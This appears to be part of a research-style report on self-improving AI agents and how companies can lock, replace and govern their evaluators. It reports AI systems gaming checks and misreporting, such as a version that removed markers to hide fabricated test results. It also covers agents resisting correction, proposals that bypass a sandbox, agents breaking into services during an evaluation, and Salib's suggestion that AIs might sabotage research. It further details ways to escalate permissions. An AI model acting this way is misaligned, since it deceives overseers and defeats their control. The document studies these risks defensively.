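The rock collector in the second row is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. It never tampers by giving itself an easy goal, but it preserves a mistake by avoiding the person who would correct it. The agent in the third row plans much like the ignorant agent, whose indifference seemed like a weakness in 2016 because it might damage itself by accident. Here that indifference is useful because it leaves the agent no reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A company that wants an agent that accepts correction still needs a lock on the scorer, because the agent's own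 planning doesn't protect it.

The agent in the fourth row learns what the user wants by relying on the designer's assumptions about how the user's feedback relates to the intended goal. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

Everitt and colleagues reach these results by drawing a diagram of which events can cause which others. An agent has a reason to influence something only if a path of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If a design removes every such path through the reward function, the agent has no reason to tamper with that function, however capable it becomes. However, the method cannot prove that an agent does have a reason to tamper.

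The proofs again depend on assumptions that may fail. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function's later settings. For agents that foresee changes to their goals, the function must also provide no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

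Input tampering needs separate remedies. One is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of raw sensor readings. The car's faulty receiver might report that the car has arrived while its internal model still places it on the road. This remedy works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

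Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to tamper with the process. But their designs are specifications for idealised agents, and they call turning them into practical training methods "an important next step". Companies can build isolation and encryption now, and these protect against agents that cannot yet break them.

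### Would a capable agent protect its own goals?

One objection to locking the tests is that a capable agent would not need the lock. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it. On this view, an agent that wants to fix bugs would refuse to loosen the tests, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children.

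The 2016 paper confirms this argument only for the realistic agent. An agent's goals do not protect it if it cannot foresee how an edit will change its later behaviour, and an agent that values future scores by future standards has a reason to edit those standards. Existing coding agents often cannot tell whether a change to their own tools will help, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of relying on a prediction. It would be odd to rely on such agents' foresight to protect the evaluator.

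The reply also protects wrong goals just as strongly. Suppose the company's scorer counts closed bug reports, whether or not anyone fixed the bug. The agent earns 10 by closing reports carelessly. If the company corrects the scorer, the agent will work carefully and close fewer reports, which the current scorer would score at 4. A realistic agent compares 10 with 4 and resists the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, along with two related ones. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected score.

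It also seems unsafe to hope that a capable agent with wrong goals would edit itself to have good ones. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* rejects a plan to trick an AI into doing this by making it believe it already wants a wonderful future. The essay argues that turning alien goals into good ones may be about as hard as building a well-behaved AI from scratch, and that an AI able to do it would probably notice the trick.

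In training, an agent may learn a goal that merely correlates with high scores instead of learning the evaluator's standard. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that was rewarded in training for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Such an agent might protect its goal of collecting keys but have no reason to protect a program that counts opened chests. A coding agent could likewise protect its learned goals and treat the test suite as an obstacle.

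### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib, a law professor, extends the idea of goal preservation, arguing that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI that builds or becomes a more capable version of itself faces the same danger, since the new version's goals might conflict with its own. Salib uses words such as "fear" for convenience, and says his argument requires only that AIs act as if they had such attitudes.

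His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. Training rewards it for bending wire into clips, so it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a failure and a rival for metal. Copying the reward function therefore does not copy the goal, and the first AI cannot easily copy the goal directly, because nobody knows how to find it among billions of weights.

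Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Salib rates three of the six possible orders as highly dangerous at first sight, because in each the AI learns to align its successors early enough that it never has a reason to pause. He considers a different order much more likely. The AI would probably learn to recognise the risk first, since most people can do that, then to improve itself, which takes expert knowledge, and finally to align its successors, since nobody has yet solved alignment. It would then stop at roughly human-level ability and wait until it could improve safely.

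Salib adds that if the dangerous orders were likely after all, alignment would have to be easier than he thinks, which would be good news for people too. This step is weaker, because an AI with a simple goal might find it easier to pass on that goal than people find it to specify everything they care about. Some improvements may also carry little risk to the AI's goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a limited and fairly safe kind of self-improvement, though he suggests that a large gain in speed could still change what a system values.

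In a footnote, Salib excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, and he calls using such systems to improve AI a serious danger. This is the most important limit on his argument for deciding which parts to open. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a change because a selection rule favours it, whether or not the change fits any goals the model inside may have. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code used in the work on later models, under human direction. These examples do not refute Salib, whose prediction concerns systems that act on their own goals, but they show that improvement can proceed without a system that has improvement as a goal.

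He also suggests that AIs that feared more capable successors might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. He presents this as a possible benefit, since it might prevent people from building something worse. But a company that needed to correct its own system would face the same kind of resistance as in the rock collector example, on a larger scale.

### Recorded cases

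In the experiments described below, some systems altered the scorer's input, proposed bypassing a safeguard, or exploited a judge's mistakes. Researchers did not observe a self-improving system rewriting its own scoring code, but they usually keep that code out of reach, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a system could edit it.

The closest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, the base model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without using the tool, for example reporting that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the program to reduce this behaviour. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks, using markers that recorded genuine tool use. In a run of 150 iterations, one version removed the markers, so the checker could no longer detect fabricated tool use,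 and it received a perfect score of 2.0. The second-best version scored 1.67 and partly reduced the problem.

The checking functions were hidden from the agent while it edited itself, and it did not alter them, so its cheating was input tampering in the 2019 paper's terms. The company in the running example would therefore have to protect the logs, markers and test results that the scorer relies on, as well as the file that computes the score. Hiding the checking functions seems to have helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw such cheating more often when the agent could read them. This example is one version from a small experiment, but that version scored highest, so a company that deployed the top scorer would have chosen it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring giving the system a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

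*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* tested a safeguard by telling the model that generated code should run in a sandbox, then counting how often it proposed an improved program that disabled the sandbox. The researchers searched the text of these programs for either of two fragments and counted any match as unsafe, without running the code. The count can therefore include code that would never have run and miss programs that avoid the sandbox in some other way. In one example, GPT-4 proposed scoring candidate programs outside the sandbox and then running only the best ones inside it, by which time a harmful program could already have deleted files. This looks like an ordinary way to sort candidates, so a reviewer who looked only for signs of bad intent could miss it. Permissions that the program cannot change would stop it whatever its purpose.

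Other systems have exploited a scorer without changing it. Salib cites game-playing AIs that lost points for dying, so they learned to crash the game just before defeat. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* mentions a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the best measurements of this kind. A language model answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training pushed it towards answers that the judge accepted. Zhou measured true accuracy against a set of correct answers that neither the judge nor the training process used. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The result was similar in all three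 runs.

Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate *p* is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

and the gap between the pass rate and the truth is

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

In one run, the judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training and 91 percent afterwards. If 80 of 100 answers were wrong, it would now accept about 73 of those 80. The judge's score can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right can gain little by exploiting the judge this way.

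The other settings fit this pattern. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could write it out, it was right about 84 percent of the time and the gap fell to 0.09. On a test of factual questions where it was 89 percent accurate, there was no inflation. The headline figure therefore describes a weakened model with at most a few billion weights, and it would be wrong to expect the same gap from a strong model on easy tasks. But a self-improving system has the most to gain on tasks it usually fails, where the bound does little to limit the gap.

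A control experiment suggests that the judge was the cause. Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct ones, instead of answers the judge approved. The gap stayed almost unchanged and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Adding judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three judges from different model families passed an answer only if all three accepted it, but after training it still let through 65 percent of the wrong answers on average, up from 44 percent. The judges tended to find the same wrong answers plausible.

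A system that learns to exploit one evaluator may also become more likely to interfere with another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites experiments in which models that learned to game some environments went on to tamper with their rewards. The order in which a company makes components editable therefore matters, because an agent might learn this behaviour while it can edit only its notes and apply it later, when it has access to the scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

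Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. Telling it to solve the problem again while it looked at the proposed answer barely helped, and it still accepted 72 percent. Training against the stricter judge kept false acceptances at zero.

The protection depends on the judge's skill. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can approve a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7 percent here. If the tasks become so hard that the judge fails 60 percent of them, the guaranteed limit rises to 60 percent, and the judge will also reject many correct answers that it could not find itself. A locked judge can therefore become inadequate as the system it grades improves.

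## Replacing the evaluator under fixed conditions

A company that locks its evaluator will still need to replace it eventually, and will then have to change the scoring standard without losing the ability to tell whether the agent is improving.

### Why a fixed evaluator becomes inadequate

A fixed evaluator can stop distinguishing good versions from better ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better AI writers of scientific papers in which the same AI reviewer judged every version. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the comparison set. A writer that improved further would have received the same perfect score, so the search could not favour it. The perfect score was also a poor sign of quality, because this reviewer matched the known decisions on only 78 percent of its anchor papers. In a run that could replace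 the reviewer, the match rate was 91 percent.

Many tasks have no reliable automatic test, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Grader?* No program can score a new scientific paper the way a test suite scores a bug fix, so a model often has to judge it. Such a judge goes out of date as the agent improves, according to *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026). A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, while a stronger one may produce plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find.

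A fixed evaluator can also favour the same fault in every round. Gong and colleagues measure this with the *selection-induced risk shift*, which compares the average harm rate before and after selection:

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

Here *q*ₖ is the weight of candidate *k* among the proposals, *p*ₖ is its weight after selection, and *r*ₖ is its rate of harmful actions according to a separate, fixed reference. Suppose the updater proposes two versions equally often, with harm rates of 0.10 and 0.30, for an average of 0.20. The second might be the coding agent that saved a workaround for a permission check as a skill. If the evaluator always chooses the second version, the average rises to 0.30, so selection has added 0.10. Choosing at random would leave the average at 0.20.

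If the evaluator's blind spot remains, the next round has the same bias and starts from the riskier version. The company can calculate the shift only if it keeps the rejected proposals and tests them the same way as the accepted ones. This measurement covers one kind of harm and one set of proposals. It does not show why the updater produced a risky proposal or whether accepting it caused a later failure.

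### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

Iacob and colleagues released the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026 and have since revised the paper. It builds on Hyperagents and adds evaluators to the code that each version's meta agent may edit. In the paper-writing experiment, for example, a child may contain a rewritten reviewer. Writing a new reviewer does not put it in charge, however. A program that no version can edit decides which reviewer scores the search:

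1. The program freezes a copy of the current evaluator. This begins an *epoch*, a period in which the scoring standard does not change.
2. The frozen copy scores the work of every version that the search tests. Meanwhile, the meta agents keep editing, and some of their edits produce new evaluators, called challengers.
3. The program tests the challengers on an anchor. For paper reviewers, this is a set of real papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
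4. At a checkpoint, the program compares the challengers with the current evaluator and installs the one with the best anchor result. The current evaluator wins ties.
5. If the evaluator has changed, the program erases every score that depended on the old one and begins a new epoch.

A challenger might do well on a few anchor cases by luck, so step 4 uses a cautious estimate instead of raw accuracy. For an evaluator *e* that has judged *S* cases correctly and *F* cases wrongly, the estimate is

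$$b(e) = \text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each level of accuracy is, given those results. Under this model, the true accuracy exceeds the distribution's 5th percentile with 95 percent probability. The 5th percentile is about 0.64 for a challenger that gets 9 of 10 cases right and about 0.78 for a current evaluator that gets 85 of 100 right, so the current evaluator stays in use despite its lower raw accuracy.

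Step 5 removes only the scores that involved the old evaluator. In a coding run, a version keeps its results on executable tests but loses the old code reviewer's verdicts. All versions stay in the archive, and the new evaluator scores an old version only when the search returns to it. Iacob and colleagues also ran a control that kept the old scores, and there the old evaluator's verdicts still largely determined the search after a replacement. The ranking of versions stayed almost the same as before, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

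Re-scoring takes a lot of compute, so the checkpoints get further apart, at 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule limits the work to 24,576 re-scored records. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, the limit would be about 75 million.

The code that runs the search and calculates scores stays fixed, as do the anchor, the total budget and the checkpoint schedule. The meta agent receives task results only from a training set. The program uses a separate validation set to select versions and evaluators, and a final test set plays no part in the search. The system can therefore propose a new evaluator, but it cannot control the comparison that determines whether to install it.

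### How much worse a new evaluator can be

The comparison in step 4 can still pick the wrong evaluator, because it uses estimates. Let *Q*(*e*) be an evaluator's exact score on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate *b*(*e*) is within *η* of the exact score. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so *b*(new) is at least *b*(old). It follows that

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge b(e_{\text{new}}) - \eta \ge b(e_{\text{old}}) - \eta \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

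If the estimates are accurate to 0.02, a replacement can lower the exact score by at most 0.04. In the worst case, the old evaluator has an exact score of 0.84 but an estimate of 0.82, and the challenger that replaces it has an exact score just above 0.80 but an estimate just above 0.82.

The same argument applies to every candidate, so the winner is within 2*η* of the best one. Losses therefore cannot add up across replacements as long as displaced evaluators remain candidates at later checkpoints. If the company discards them, ten replacements could lower the score by up to 0.40.

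Estimating accuracy to within 0.02 is hard with a small anchor. In the earlier example, the current evaluator's cautious estimate of 0.78 is 0.07 below its accuracy on 100 cases. If those cases were the whole anchor, *η* could be no smaller than 0.07, and the guaranteed limit would be 0.14. The company can avoid this by testing every candidate on the whole anchor and comparing exact scores. Every replacement then raises the score.

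Even an exact score measures the evaluator only on the anchor cases. An evaluator that gets 84 of 100 anchor cases right could plausibly be right on anywhere from 76 to 90 percent of similar cases. That range does not cover kinds of cases missing from the anchor, so "quality" here means only accuracy on the kinds of cases the anchor includes.

### What the experiments found

The main baseline is HGM-H, a version of Hyperagents with a more efficient search method and evaluators that never change. The table lists how many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were used to reach each agent. Each output token counts as five input tokens.

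| Result | Fixed evaluator | Replaceable evaluator | Tokens, fixed | Tokens, replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved (DeepSWE) | 75.0% | 82.1% | 429 | 587 |
| Papers accepted, at similar cost | 21.8% | 38.8% | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| Papers accepted, best writer | 21.8% | 40.5% | 42.5 | 221.8 |
| Proof score out of 7, shorter search | 3.73 | 3.73 | 21.5 | 37.9 |
| Proof score out of 7, best prover | 3.73 | 4.33 | 21.5 | 88.0 |

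DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, already has executable tests, so the replaceable code reviewer supplied a second score. The base model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8 percent of the final test tasks in a standard scaffold at the same low reasoning effort. The baseline search found no better coder even though it continued to about 2.5 billion tokens. But the final test had only 28 tasks, so the difference between 82.1 and 75.0 percent is two tasks (23 against 21), and each kind of search was run only once. On Polyglot's 166 test tasks, the result was 71.7 against 69.9 percent, a difference of three tasks, although the new method used fewer tokens.

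It is also doubtful that a better reviewer produced the better coder. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times but generated its best coder after only the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the failing patches it judged. One of them raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36 but still accepted 23 of 25 failing patches. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these lenient reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Improvements to code that the coder and reviewer share may explain more of the gain.

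The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, was clearly better at telling passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches also judged by earlier reviewers, it accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, compared with 85 percent for the earlier reviewers. It also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47 percent compared with 89 percent. Higher anchor scores did eventually come with better judgement during the search, but a small rise in the score was not enough to show an improvement.

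The paper-writing result is larger and holds at similar cost. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged all of them. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search and might have favoured that search's writer. Without that reviewer, the best writer's average acceptance rate is still 43.7 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for the baseline. No human experts judged the papers, so the writer may have become better at convincing AI reviewers without doing better science, as the model in Zhou's experiment did with its judge.

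The same search also produced a stricter reviewer. The baseline's reviewer accepted 45 percent of human-written papers but 64 to 86 percent of papers by the AI writers. To correct this kind of leniency, the program collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score then became

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P$$

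where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are its accuracy on anchor papers with known decisions to accept and to reject, and *r*ₚ is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of human-written papers and 29 to 31 percent of those by the Red Queen writers.

Similar acceptance rates do not show that the reviewer was right about either group. The method counts every collected paper as a mistake, even if it deserved acceptance. The original reviewers had accepted half of the human-written papers, so a 32 percent acceptance rate was too strict for those as well. The reviewer was 80 percent accurate on unused papers, compared with 84 percent for an earlier reviewer in the same search. The 2*η* bound allows this drop because it now applies to the combined score instead of anchor accuracy alone. The collected papers also change at each replacement, which can shift the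 score of an unchanged reviewer. If a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the old collection and 40 percent of the new one, its score falls by 0.10.

In proof writing, the replaceable evaluator brought no gain in the shorter search. The best prover from the longer search scored 4.33, but one of the three graders had developed alongside it. The other two gave it an average of 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a hand-designed prover, which also earned full marks more often.

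These results all measure task performance, so they don't show whether safety properties survive a change of evaluator. A company could promote a code reviewer that matches human decisions more often but still ignores permission violations. Selection would then keep adding harm in every epoch. To catch this, the anchor would need cases in which a fix works but breaks a rule.

### Replacing an evaluator with fewer known answers

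An anchor of several hundred cases takes a lot of work to build, and some tasks have almost no reference cases. *Who Grades the Grader?* describes a system that assembles a metric from small detectors of particular faults. The system adjusts the metric to agree with ten reference cases, then audits it on a second anchor not used in the adjustment. The audit matters because a metric can fit ten cases by chance.

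DUET updates the grader in odd rounds and the agent in even rounds, so that a change in results is easier to attribute to one of them. The updates use no correct answers. By default, DUET uses a separate set of cases with known answers only to decide when to stop and which versions to keep.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces evaluators without using known answers. The current and proposed evaluators inspect the same completed work and write reports on it. A reviewer with fixed instructions then compares the reports twice, in opposite orders, and the proposed evaluator replaces the current one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. On 600 office workflow tasks, the system solved 37.0 percent, compared with 35.4 percent when its evaluator stayed fixed. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across three runs, which was almost 2 points for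 each method. The system also beat an adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine, which solved 33.7 percent, but the adaptation had no anchor, so this was not a test of the original design.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the evaluator itself improved. Lin and colleagues had the initial and final evaluators choose from the same six attempts at each task, and the final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often. Because the attempts were identical, the gain came from better selection.

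The fixed reviewer is also a model, so it may misread evidence in the same way as the evaluators it compares. In one case, the system mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of models judging one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by rewarding fluent writing over accuracy. Agreement between models is therefore a weak substitute for even a small set of known answers.

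### Telling a changed system from a changed evaluator

After a replacement, a falling score may mean that the agent got worse or that the evaluator became stricter. The company can separate the two by saving old versions of both and scoring every combination under the same test conditions. Suppose it does this for versions from March and June:

| | March evaluator | June evaluator |
|---|---|---|
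| March agent | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| June agent | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The company's reported score fell from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the agent improved by 0.08 on the March evaluator and by 0.10 on the June one. The reported score fell because the June evaluator gave the unchanged March agent a score 0.15 lower than the March evaluator did. Gong and colleagues call a change in the criteria for judging updates *evaluator drift*. Drift can also hide a decline if a more lenient evaluator gives a worse agent a higher score.

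If the two evaluators disagree about whether the agent improved, the company needs a reference that has never influenced selection. The system has had no chance to adapt to it, whereas both evaluators have shaped which versions survived. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping this external reference separate from the evaluators that choose updates. They add that using a different prompt or model does not make it independent, because models with shared training data may have the same blind spots.

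A fixed reference will gradually miss new kinds of failure, so the company also has to add tests. It can keep the old tests and run both sets on some of the same saved versions. If the June agent bypasses permission checks in a new test, running that test on the March agent will show whether the fault is new or went unnoticed before. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's erasure rule is compatible with this because it removes old scores from selection but allows the raw work and audit logs to remain.

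### Who may change the anchor

The anchor determines which evaluator takes over, so an error in it can affect every later version. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that one wrong label led a prompt-optimising program to delete correct compliance rules so that its output would agree with the label. With exact comparison on a 100-case anchor, a single label changes a score by 0.01, which is enough to determine the replacement when the evaluators' scores are close.

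Iacob and colleagues note that a fixed anchor prevents drift but also limits the evaluator to what the known answers can measure. The company will therefore need to correct labels and add cases over time. If the agent could make those changes, it could favour a lenient evaluator by changing the answers, without touching the evaluator's code. Gong and colleagues hold that evaluator changes must be approved by an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace, and the same reasoning applies to changes to the anchor.

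The agent can still help by reporting a label that looks wrong or suggesting a case from a recent failure. People outside the loop would check what it submits and make any changes between epochs. They would then test the current evaluator and its challengers on both the old anchor and the new one, because a challenger that wins only on the new anchor may have won because of the changed labels.

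## Who may propose, approve and install a change

The company can write "do not edit the tests" in the coding agent's instructions, but the model may overlook that line, and a later edit may delete it. A rule about the anchor or any other part works only if something the agent cannot change enforces it. Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before language models, because people who shared a computer had to run programs nobody fully trusted.

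### The reference monitor

A *reference monitor* checks every attempt by a person or program to use a file or other resource, and allows only the attempts that the rules permit. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) requires the monitor to be tamper-proof, to check every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the rules from the monitor that enforces them, so the company can change a rule without rewriting the monitor.

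In the running example, the monitor could be a short install program whose account is the only one that can write to the folder the live agent runs from. To be tamper-proof, the program needs protection for its code, list of rules and password, because an agent that can read the password can install changes itself.

The second requirement fails if the agent can change itself without going through the install program. Its command line might be able to write directly to the folder that holds its skills, or it might start a helper process that the install program never checks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protection does not cover a successor whose actions bypass the monitor.

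The size requirement is a reason not to use a language model as the monitor, because nobody can work out how a model will respond to every possible input. An engineer can read all of a 300-line program that compares file names and approvals. A model can still judge whether a change looks sensible, and its verdict can be one of the required approvals, but the program checks that they are all present. L3M, a system that Pu and colleagues describe, goes further and runs on software with machine-checked proofs of some permission properties, though those proofs do not show that a whole session is safe.

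### Dividing the powers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes two principles that help decide the rules. *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the permissions their job requires. The coding agent needs to read failure logs and edit a copy of its code, but it does not need the password to the live servers. *Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys instead of one, so that no single holder can act alone. The second key adds no protection if the agent can use both holders' accounts.

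Self-improving systems especially need this separation, because a system that writes its own tests can approve its own mistakes. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which a system rewrote both its behaviour and its tests. Its results could stay good on its own tests while getting worse on sealed ones. An outside acceptance check reduced the number of such declines.

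The table shows one way for the company to divide the powers.

| Component | Who may read it | Who may propose a change | Who approves it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent, engineers | Agent | Automatic check of the note's source and content | Memory service |
| Skills and tools | Agent, engineers | Agent | Acceptance test, plus an engineer if the tool needs new access | Install program |
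| Scaffold code | Agent, engineers | Agent | Acceptance test and one engineer | Install program |
| Updater | Agent, engineers | Agent | Acceptance test and two engineers | Install program |
| Base model | Model team | Model team; agent may suggest training examples | Model team and a safety reviewer | Model team |
| Evaluator and anchor | Evaluation team; agent reads practice tests only | Evaluation team; agent may report errors | Two people who did not write the change | Evaluation team, between epochs |
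| Permissions and logs | Security team; agent reads its own permissions and copies of task logs | Engineers; agent may request access | Two members of the security team | Security team, from an account the agent cannot reach |

The approvals get stricter further down the table because changes there affect more of what follows. Gong and colleagues recommend scaling safeguards to an update's scope, its persistence and how far it could spread. They propose four controls, all of which would apply when the agent writes its new editing tool:

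- *Modification boundaries* let the agent propose a tool but not change the security tests or widen its own permissions.
- *Checks before commitment* keep the tool in a separate copy while the company tests it. A pass provides evidence for a decision but does not authorise the installation.
- *Independent authorisation* gives that decision to someone other than the proposer.
- *Traceability* links the installed tool to its source, its test results, whoever verified it, any new permissions and everything that later depends on it.

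Gong and colleagues offer these controls as principles and do not test them as a set. They add that the controls work only where the company can enforce a boundary.

Approval and installation are separate columns because the version that runs may not be the one that was approved. Pu and colleagues report that saved models were swapped for others without authorisation in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train models. To prevent this, the approver can sign a fingerprint computed from the approved files, and the install program can refuse any files that do not match it. The fingerprint should cover skills and stored notes as well as code.

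Pu and colleagues also list the powers to interrupt a running system and to revoke an earlier approval. Whoever holds these powers needs a way to stop processes the agent has started elsewhere, since these may keep running after the main program stops.

### Who controls the permissions

Suppose any change to the tests needs two approvals. That rule is stored in a permissions file, and a change to the file needs one approval. Another file lists who may edit the permissions file, and the agent can edit this list freely. Without breaking any rule, the agent can add itself to the list, approve a change to the permissions file that removes the two-approval rule, and then edit the tests.

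The protection of a component *x* is therefore only as strong as the weakest rule above it. If *s*(*x*) is the number of outside approvals needed to change *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the rule that governs *x*, the effective protection is

$$p(x)=\min\{s(x),\ s(r(x)),\ s(r(r(x))),\ldots\}$$

Here the minimum is min{2, 1, 0} = 0. Adding a third approval for the tests would not change it, because the 0 comes from two levels up.

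If an agent can edit the rule at the top of a chain of rules, it can undo every rule below it. Pu and colleagues recommend placing final approval, the root of the permission system and the authority to restore an earlier version outside whatever a proposed change can modify. They infer this from cases in which systems tampered with their evaluation, and say that its effectiveness still needs testing. L3M requires someone other than the optimising program to control the specifications and evaluation criteria, under a separate grant of permission. AHE, another system that Pu and colleagues describe, excludes its verifier and activity recorder from the editable files.

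A flawed approval procedure can do more harm than a single flawed change. In an example from Gong and colleagues, an unsafe repair skill affects the tasks that use it, but a revised procedure for admitting skills can let in many unsafe ones. The old safety tests may also miss problems that the new procedure introduces.

The agent's memory is a poor place to record who has authority. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. An agent might save "the security team allowed this" after a single exception and then apply the note everywhere. The install program should therefore check the company's record of approvals before each change, whatever the agent's notes contain.

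### Influence on parts the agent cannot edit

Write protection stops the agent from changing a file, but the agent may still be able to change what the program in it reads, learns from or runs. A locked scorer can give a false result if the agent can edit its input, as the missing log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

Memory provides one such route. If the locked code reviewer reads the agent's notes for background, and one note describes a risky shortcut as standard practice, the reviewer may accept the shortcut. One remedy is to label each piece of stored information with its origin and limit what it can authorise on that basis. PerMIT, which Pu and colleagues describe, requires approval of the exact value and the specific tool before information from the environment can reach a sensitive operation. A machine-checked proof supports this protection, but it assumes that the source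 labels are correct and that nobody can alter the storage. It also assumes that the approval screen shows the true value, so the screen needs protection too.

Checking each stored item separately may not be enough. Pu and colleagues describe attacks that spread a harmful objective across several skills, and others that combine experiences which each passed as harmless. The company therefore has to test the whole set of notes and skills it will run.

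People who supply test tasks or training data can also influence how a system changes. In an experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave Hyperagents benchmark tasks with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no trusted authority has vouched for them. The meta agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. Anyone who could add tasks to the benchmark therefore had, in effect, some power to change the agent without editing its code.

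Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction, but a benchmark that explicitly penalised the vulnerability did in the run the researchers tested. This limited evidence suggests that a company should test for the specific fault after cleaning the data, because a clean benchmark does not select against harmful behaviour that does not lower the score.

The agent can also influence its reviewer if the company trains a new reviewer on changes that the old one accepted. The agent wrote those changes, so the new reviewer may learn to treat the agent's habits as normal. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator with previously selected outputs may reinforce its blind spots.

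### Shared code

The Red Queen Gödel Machine shows that overlap between an agent and its evaluator can be common. In its DeepSWE run, 52 accepted patches changed code, and 83 percent of them modified code that the coder and reviewer shared, or modified both roles. On Polyglot, the share was 90 percent. One patch in the line that led to the best DeepSWE coder split the reviewer's work into two model calls and rewrote the coder's instructions.

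Iacob and colleagues present this as a benefit, since one edit can improve both roles. The reviewer that scored the search was a frozen copy, so the patches could change only the challengers. The 83 percent figure therefore measures overlap in the code, not successful interference.

Without the frozen copy, the same overlap would be dangerous. Suppose the company locks the reviewer's file, but the reviewer calls a shared function that shortens long patches before the model reads them. The agent edits this function to save money, and the function now drops everything after the first 500 lines. The reviewer can no longer detect a fault on line 600, even though its own file has not changed.

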